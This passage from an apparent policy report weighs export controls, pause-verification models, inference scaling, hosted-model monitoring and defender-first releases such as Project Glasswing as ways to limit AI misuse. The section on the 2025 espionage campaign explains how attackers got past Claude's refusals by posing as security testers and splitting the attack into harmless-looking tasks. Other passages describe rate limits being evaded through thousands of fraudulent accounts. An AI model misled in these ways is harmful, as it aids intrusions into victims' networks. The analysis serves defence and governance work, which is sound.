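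The American rule of November 2026 makes part of this proposal law, though its purpose is to restrict Chinese companies and a few others. Chip suppliers must ask about a foreign data centre's customer checks, record the answers, and warn the centre that a later change in whom it serves may need permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), makes customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip sales to China.

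Lawyers who advise data centres recommend even closer monitoring. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that operators add up each customer group's computing across linked sites, ask whether customers will train models, and reserve the right to audit them or cut them off. If many operators follow this advice, much of the monitoring will take place under private contracts. But the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

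The main limitation of customer checks in preventing misuse is that they establish who a customer is, and a criminal may look like an ordinary customer. The checks also apply only to amounts of compute far larger than an attacker needs to run or adapt a model. A provider might still notice harmful use of a model it hosts, but only if it monitors what people do with the model as well as how many chips they rent.

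### Developers' own reports

Only the developer knows how it made a model, including which data it used, whether it trained the model on the outputs of another company's model, and how much further training it did. A regulator can therefore learn far more from a developer's report than from the hardware, and the report can include test results.

Regulators can partly check a developer's report of a training run against sales, electricity and cloud records. If a developer had 32,000 H100s for 90 days and reported a model trained with 10^25 operations, about 90% of its capacity would be unaccounted for. The developer may have used it for something innocent, such as experiments or serving customers, but the regulator would know to ask. Without reports, outsiders have to estimate training compute, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4.

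A finished model can sometimes also provide evidence of which chips trained it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Such evidence might support a prosecution, but it comes too late to stop the training run.

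Regulators can miss a growing danger even with accurate reports of training compute, because distillation, better algorithms or more computation per question can make models more capable while training compute stays low.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-documented case of suspected chip diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and ChinaTalk cites a reported total of at least $7.5 billion.

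Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the timeline from a statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed publicly in November 2026. They announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

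According to a New York Times report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia listed the company. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of its chips. Even a correct count would not show who was using the chips remotely.

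Megaspeed had contracted to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, but the landlord ended the contract in April 2026. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for roughly 55,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Investigators had noticed suspicious activity roughly two years before the departments confirmed the criminal case. An investigation that long can lead to smugglers being punished and can deter others, but a developer could finish several frontier runs in the meantime, and seizing the chips afterwards would not remove copies of the models.

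Despite this case, the government does sometimes act against chip smuggling. The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other or related investigations. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has also passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Employees may know who a centre's real customers are when the documents do not show it, so rewarding whistleblowers could be a cheap addition to technical monitoring.

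### Doubts about enforcement of the American rule

ChinaTalk says the November rule could be very effective because it legally covers nearly all the visible frontier computing that Chinese companies rent. But ChinaTalk warns that computing already reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries that appear unconnected to them. The rule's presumption against suppliers whose data centres refuse to answer questions does not help when a data centre gives false answers.

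The exemption for recommender systems creates another difficulty, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. BIS has to decide how to verify that customers use exempt computing only for recommender systems. This matters a great deal because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Katten also found that the document contradicts itself, since the rule exempts recommender systems but the introduction says that operators serving them will need a licence after 90 days.

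There are also doubts about the political will to enforce chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been accused of stalling action against chip diversion. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* says the New York Times has alleged that he tried to weaken restrictions on sales to China, although the departments' joint statement credits him with the Megaspeed investigation. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang, who had resigned during the Megaspeed controversy.

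Recent decisions give some reason to expect enforcement. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. If Congress passes it, it would help to resolve doubts about BIS's legal authority. It is still unclear how BIS will treat the roughly one hundred additional case-by-case applications it now expects each year.

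### How growing compute shortens the time to detect a breach

An international pause would need faster monitoring than export controls do, because a country that complies must have time to respond when another cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how that time changes. Gan is mainly concerned with catastrophic failures and loss of control over AI, but the same timing problem would affect a verified training limit meant to delay misuse.

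In his main example, two countries stop making their models more capable, and one is six months behind. Both keep building data centres, so their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year it would have four times as much compute and need 8.6 months, and after two years it would have 16 times as much and need 5.7 months. The leader's visible advantage would stay the same, but after two years the leader would have less than half as long to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

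Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. He assumes that inspectors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of *m* discoveries per month. If they have *w* months, then:

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

He gives each country a value of 2.5 for a pause that holds, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1.0 for the open race that would follow discovery. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Reaching that chance requires an average of 0.032 discoveries per month if there are 12 months to find a breach, or 0.067 if there are 5.7 months.

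Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27 × *m* for each country. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for monitoring that makes more than 0.056 discoveries per month. That rate deters cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is the case until month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them.

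| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and no help from its methods | It cannot begin |

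Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario, so these dates are not forecasts. He assumes that discoveries are always true and public, and that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that period also shrank as compute grew, the agreement might last only 12.4 months. He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first.

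The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from letting compute grow while capability stands still. Response time would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped the growth of compute, so a chip register would be useful even during a pause. The problem could be worse in reality than in the model, since a secret run of a given size would use a smaller share of a country's chips each year and might become harder to find. Better inspection technology could make such runs easier to find.

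An agreement could deter both governments from cheating and still be unlikely to catch a cheater in time to prevent a dangerous model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of catching up before anyone discovers it. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require about 0.19 discoveries per month. That is six times the minimum level of monitoring and more than three times what either country would pay for.

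## Whether limits on deployment compute can reduce misuse

Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training cannot stop anyone from using it. But an attacker still needs chips to run it, so governments could try to restrict this deployment compute or ask the companies that supply it to watch for misuse.

Through inference scaling, deployment compute affects how difficult a task a model can manage. It also limits how many tasks the model can do:

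tasks per day = compute available per day / compute per task

With the same chips, an attacker who uses 100 times as much compute on each task completes only 1% as many tasks. A limit on chips would therefore make attackers choose between a few difficult attacks and many easy ones.

### Inference scaling and training thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that extra computation at the point of use could break the system of training thresholds. He was writing after reports that AI companies were gaining little from larger pre-training runs, and after OpenAI had shown that its o1 model did better at mathematics when it reasoned for longer. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. Ord's rule of thumb takes a value in between:

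effective pre-training compute = actual pre-training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations that used 10,000 times the normal amount of inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Its training compute would be below the EU's threshold, even though it performed like a model well above the American states' threshold. To match a model trained with 10^26 operations, it would need about 720 times the normal inference, so an answer that usually cost one cent would cost about $7.

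The rule has limits, because many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau where more compute adds nothing. Ord thought that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. But the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

A regulator can't just add inference compute to the training total, because the amount of inference depends on what each user does with the model. Ord suggested one possible fix, which is to keep a threshold of 10^26 operations for all models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference. He conceded that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

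Since then, training runs have grown beyond GPT-4's scale, and developers have also increased inference compute. Much of the extra inference now takes place during reinforcement learning, a possibility Ord also discussed, and the American state laws count it there. The plateaus have moved too, at least in hacking, where Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's token limit.

Ord's lower threshold would have covered Kimi K2.5 and similar open-weight models that fall below the EU's. But developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the condition about inference would exclude few models. The rule would in effect be a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which a developer could reach for about $700,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

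Ord also expected inference scaling to make open-weight and stolen models less dangerous, because whoever ran them would have to pay for the extra computation. Falling prices weaken this protection. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 to $400 in two years.

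Gundlach and colleagues' evidence of falling prices is weakest for software engineering, the tested skill closest to hacking. It covers only 19 models and is compatible with no fall in price. They also found that the average cost of running a whole test stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The newest capabilities may therefore remain expensive to use while older ones become cheap. That would hinder an attacker who needs the best model, but not one who needs a particular skill.

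### How much compute an attack needs

Ord expects extra inference to help most with long tasks and with tasks whose solutions are easy to check. Hacking often fits, because a program that exploits a flaw either works or fails, and the model can try again within seconds. A model advising on laboratory work can't check its advice by thinking for longer, because somebody has to do the experiment. So more deployment compute probably increases the danger from cyberattacks more than the danger from biological weapons.

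The amounts required also vary widely. The table uses AISI's estimate that a full attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, or about 46 cents per million tokens. Applying that price to every row is only roughly right, because suppliers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The last column assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and that the token price covers only that rental.

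| Misuse | Tokens | Cost | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with one document | 10,000 | Less than 1 cent | 8 seconds |
| Advice to a laboratory novice, 100 answers a day for eight weeks | 5.6 million | $2.60 | 1.3 hours |
| One attempt to attack a company's network | 100 million | $46 | 23 hours |
| One attempt on each of 10,000 networks | 1 trillion | $460,000 | 230,000 hours |

No practical limit on compute would prevent the first three. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a real example of the first kind, in which Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic was suspicious partly because a military institute was to do the work. Measuring the compute used would not have revealed the request's content or the institution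 involved, which were the warning signs.

A limit could slow the large campaign. The attacker would need about 1,370 H100s to finish it in a week. With 750, about the most that a restricted customer can rent under the new American rule, it would take almost two weeks, and with 26 it would take a year. The delay would help if the victims can repair the flaw in the meantime. But at AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per attempt, 35 chips would be enough to finish in a week. The American rule also doesn't apply to most criminals, and an attacker could spread the work across several suppliers, because separate attacks don't need closely connected chips.

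These are costs per attempt, and GLM-5.2 never completed the simulated attack. If an open-weight model cost the same to run and succeeded once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, each success would cost $460 on average. Attacking real networks with active defenders would cost more.

An attacker who wants to run a model privately also needs enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion parameters, Ord's rough figure for GPT-4's level, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone takes 13 chips, or 7 if they are compressed to 4 bits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2 and co-wrote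 the framework, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the memory requirement holds regardless.

The barrier is much lower for someone willing to rent. Sixteen H100s would cost $32 an hour at the assumed price, and several companies sell access to open-weight models by the token, which requires no hardware or special skill. The barrier therefore mainly affects people who want to hide their activity from every supplier. It may not keep a given level of ability out of their reach for long, since models that fit on a consumer chip have trailed the frontier in general performance by a year or less.

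### What hosted services can monitor

The provider of a hosted model can see both what attackers ask it to do and how much compute they use. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reviews the public documentation of services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four link requests to an account, count the tokens and limit how fast each customer can use the service. They can also filter outputs and withdraw access. Anthropic's policy lets it slow, suspend or terminate a customer's use. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models.

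Rate limits restrict large campaigns much more than single attacks. In May 2026 Anthropic's entry-level tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest standard tier allowed up to 10 million. If all the tokens in AISI's simulated attack counted towards the limit, an entry-level customer would need at least 2.3 days for one attempt and 63 years for 10,000. A top-tier customer could process the tokens for 10,000 attempts in 69 days.

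An attacker can get around such limits by opening more accounts. With 3,500 entry-level accounts, the 10,000 attempts would take less than a week. The number of accounts comes from a real case, although the purpose there was to copy a model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026. Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, or about one per account every 100 seconds if spread evenly, which would not look unusual for an automated business service.

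Better identity checks would make it harder to open thousands of false accounts. The four companies verify accounts, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full know-your-customer checks that banks perform. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. Full checks are harder to apply to model users than to customers renting training clusters, who are few and place large orders. A hosted model may have millions of users. Many of them reach it through another company's app, so the provider knows the app's developer but not the person typing.

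Identity checks triggered by a spending threshold would miss an attack that costs $46. Requiring them for access to particular abilities, such as advanced hacking, would make more sense, as companies do under managed access. Ordinary users could then remain largely anonymous. An intelligence service or a well-organised gang could still pass the checks with a front company or stolen documents, so the provider would also have to monitor what verified customers do.

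### The espionage campaign of 2025

A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says a handful of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

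The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself, and their software combined the results. These methods got round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic detected the attackers in mid-September because their activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims.

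Anthropic detected the campaign after the attackers had broken into some networks. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. But in the examples it gives, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw and two to six hours to extract information from a database. A provider that needs two days to recognise an attack could miss an entire intrusion. There was also evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, and banning the attackers' Claude accounts would not have ended that access to the victims' networks.

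Compute limits would hardly have helped against the campaign. AISI later found that a full attempt with one of Anthropic's Opus models cost $85. At that price, ten attempts on each of 30 targets would cost about $25,500. According to Anthropic, Claude received thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, often several per second. Anthropic had at first mistakenly reported thousands per second. The highest standard tier in 2026 allows 4,000 requests a minute, or about 67 per second, so a single legitimate-looking business account could have sent them all.

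The case is still evidence for hosting. The company could block the accounts, warn the victims and use what it had learned to improve its detection. The developer of a downloaded model could have done none of these things, because it would not have known about the attack. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work.

In more recent cases, attackers have continued to misuse AI, mostly with less powerful models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes operations by suspected state groups, criminals and others over the previous nine months. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that one was a Russia-linked espionage campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations. Apart from one case of distillation, none of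 the operations Anthropic described involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' stricter safeguards may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Published cases can't settle whether limits on deployment compute reduce misuse, because they include only the attackers who were caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports an analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* reports that these were only some of the accounts banned in that period. Martin notes that Anthropic has not published overall figures on the misuse it detects. Even those figures would not give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

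### Twenty ways to govern deployed models

*Beyond Training* assesses 20 mechanisms that governments or companies could use after a model's release. Six monitor use, seven verify information about models and their use, and seven restrict what users or models can do. Ansari gave each one of four ratings:

- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the main technical component.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work.
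- Requires R&D: important components are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the less favourable rating. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

Ansari rated 15 of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, including account identification, rate limits, output filters and suspension. Two were near-term, two required R&D and one was speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that commercial components exist, so Ansari separately judged how well each mechanism would work against different adversaries. The table shows how many were adequate against a malicious user and against a malicious deployer, which is an organisation that runs the model or builds it into a service.

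| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms were inadequate against a highly capable deployer, meaning one with the resources of a state. The other three gave partial protection: running the model in secure hardware that certifies what the model is doing, cryptographically signing its use of tools, and rate limits. A state can run models on its own chips, where it can switch off filters and falsify records.

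The counts are judgements based mostly on companies' documentation, and Ansari did not test the mechanisms against real attacks. Some of the 20 mechanisms, such as recording which sources a model used, have little to do with serious misuse. But the general pattern is convincing because most of the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately takes over the deployer's role, and no outside company can monitor their use or suspend their access. If they use an open-weight model through a commercial host, that host can still apply filters and close accounts. Ansari concludes that governing the chips is the only remaining option for private use. This is a weak fallback against misuse because a server with 16 chips is far too small for current chip controls to cover.

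Monitoring can delay the misuse of a new ability only while the ability is confined to hosted models. For hacking abilities, that period has recently been about four to seven months. The delay may be longer for people who lack the skill to run an open-weight model or who don't realise that their use of a hosted service is monitored.

### The privacy objection

Monitoring what people ask a model is more intrusive than monitoring a company's training runs, because a conversation with a chatbot may include somebody's medical history or a dispute with an employer. Ansari considers monitoring conversations closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may not allow as much of it as effective enforcement might need.

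Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate monitoring system can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning an attack, and an automated system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations that staff then read would belong to an attacker.

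One reply is that companies can start with less sensitive information, such as the timing and volume of requests or links between accounts, and read conversations only when several warning signs coincide. The espionage case gives this some support, since its individual tasks looked harmless and the sustained activity exposed the attackers. Companies can also delete logs after a fixed period, but an investigator who learns of an attack two months later may find nothing. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of having their content kept for abuse monitoring, which protects confidential work but could hide misuse by those customers or their users.

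Secure hardware might eventually reduce the conflict, because a chip could certify that a particular model and safety filter had processed a request without showing the request to the regulator. Ansari rates the basic technology as near-term, but the four companies don't yet offer it through their ordinary model services, and no law sets out how a regulator could require it. The certificate would prove only that the filter had run, so it would be little help against attackers who have learned to get past the filter.

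Supporters of monitoring can also point out that banks and telephone companies already watch for crime under legal supervision, and that AI companies keep logs for their own purposes. A law could require companies to keep those logs and limit who sees them. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing as a protection in the oversight of training, but this would not work for deployed models, because a request for help with a weapon can be as short as any other. The closest equivalent would be to reserve identity checks and human review for people who seek access to dangerous abilities, and use only automated filters for everyone else.

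## Whether delay helps defenders more than attackers

If chip controls, closed weights and monitoring together postpone an attack tool by six months, the public gets six months without attacks that use it, even if defenders do nothing. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, and any further benefit depends on how defenders use it. A delay can also leave defenders worse off, because they may want the same tool, and a restriction may keep it from a hospital for longer than from a foreign intelligence service.

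### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A laboratory has already trained an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide who may use it. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies and organised criminals may steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and mostly use whatever is public and easy to run. The defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that look after software, often with little money.

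Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate per year, so its average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. After t years:

chance of having a substitute = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Restriction favours whichever of the two groups finds substitutes faster.

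That advantage does not settle whether the laboratory should publish the weights. Publication would give the model to everybody who still lacked it after a year, which is 39% of the sophisticated attackers, 50% of the defenders and nearly all the opportunistic attackers. If the two groups of attackers could do equal harm with the model, publication would break even only if the model prevented about 2.8 times as much harm when all the defenders had it as it caused when all of either group of attackers had it. Large benefits from open models outside security would lower that ratio, and the inability to recall published weights would raise it.

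### A head start for selected defenders

A laboratory can compromise by giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. The head start protects people only if the defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the model. Commey gives the chance of this as:

chance = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the length of the head start in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the head start ends.

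| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 5.5 months (s = 2.2) | 1 year | 0.53 |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 5.5 months (s = 2.2) | 2 years | 0.53 |
| 2.4 months (m = 5) | 5.5 months (s = 2.2) | 1 year | 0.69 |
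| 24 months (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 1 year | 0.11 |

With a wait of 5.5 months, the middle of the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models in hacking, extending the head start from one year to two adds almost nothing to the defenders' chance, because one side has usually finished within the first year. Doubling the defenders' speed raises their chance from 53% to 69%.

Compute limits affect s. If an export rule set the developers of open-weight models back by three months of compute, and this delayed their models by six weeks, the attackers' average wait would rise from 5.5 months to 7, and the defenders' chance of finishing first would rise from 53% to 58%. That would help defenders, but faster patching could easily help them more.

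The formula assumes that attackers who have not yet found a substitute are equally likely to find one in any month. With s = 2.2, they have a 17% chance in the first month, which is plausible for theft but not for the release of an equivalent open-weight model. If a substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders with m = 2.5 would have a 68% chance of finishing first. But the formula also leaves out leaks by the selected defenders, and secrets about software flaws do leak. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026, details of serious flaws in the programming languages PHP and Java came out before the agreed dates, and developers had to rush out the fixes.

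### Four release policies compared

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about attackers, defenders, benefits and losses. The table shows how often each policy did the most good overall.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Share of combinations it won |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that users can remove | 43.6% |
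| Defender-first release | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the model on its own servers or limits it to approved users | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of values chosen for each assumption, so Commey warns against reading them as probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access comes out best in 32.3% of the combinations, almost as many as safeguarded open weights.

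Whether controlled access wins depends more on how much harm opportunistic misuse does than on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the combinations in which that harm is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% of those in which it is in the highest quarter. It wins 25.3% of the combinations in which attackers find substitutes most slowly and 12.9% of those in which they do so fastest. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when many unskilled people could do serious harm with a model and sophisticated attackers would struggle to replace it.

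Nobody has measured the rates for real attackers or defenders. The open-weight lag is only a rough guide to s, since an attacker may steal a model before an equivalent open-weight model is released, or may need months to put a downloaded one to use. The evidence about m is better because one developer has tried a defender-first policy on a large scale.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI runs a similar but broader programme that gives vetted defenders different levels of access to a cybersecurity model.

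Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the project's first results, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has benefited more slowly. Anthropic scans this software itself, and its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how far its findings had progressed by 2 November.

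| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. By then the defenders' head start was running out, since open-weight models had recently trailed the leading models by four to seven months. At that pace, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November.

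Critics think even these figures overstate the project's results. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger, which lists findings individually. In September the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws but the ledger listed only 202, and he could not explain the difference. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by November the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 217 were fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as vulnerabilities of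 low severity.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and he accepts that AI is valuable for finding them. It was also early to judge the maintainers by his November figures, because Anthropic had added 4,613 of the ledger's entries after his September analysis. But Anthropic does not dispute the main problem, and calls human review the "rate limiting step". It has widened access to the model while shifting its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

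### Why patching is slower than finding flaws

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but each finding needs human attention. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already reported it and judge how dangerous it is. A maintainer has to write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. Users then have to test the fix on their own systems and install it, often while keeping a service running. Rushing these steps can also cause damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

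Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code avoid much of this coordination. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a less capable model that was already public.

Installing a fix takes longer than writing it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported by SecurityWeek (2026), found that the median time for organisations to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. They patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38%. These figures, which predate Mythos Preview, suggest that a flaw everyone treats as urgent can go from report to full repair in about two months, well within the open-weight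 lag, but that organisations leave most flaws open for much longer.

Attackers have meanwhile got faster. In 2018 they began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released. By 2025 they were starting an estimated seven days before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Google has found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human help, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). So when defenders use a head start to fix a flaw, users still need to install the patch before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw.

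Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready has become riskier too. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, as saying they have seen other researchers independently discover flaws that AI tools had already found. The developers will publish fixes more often instead of collecting them into large releases.

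Other suppliers are also releasing patches faster. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

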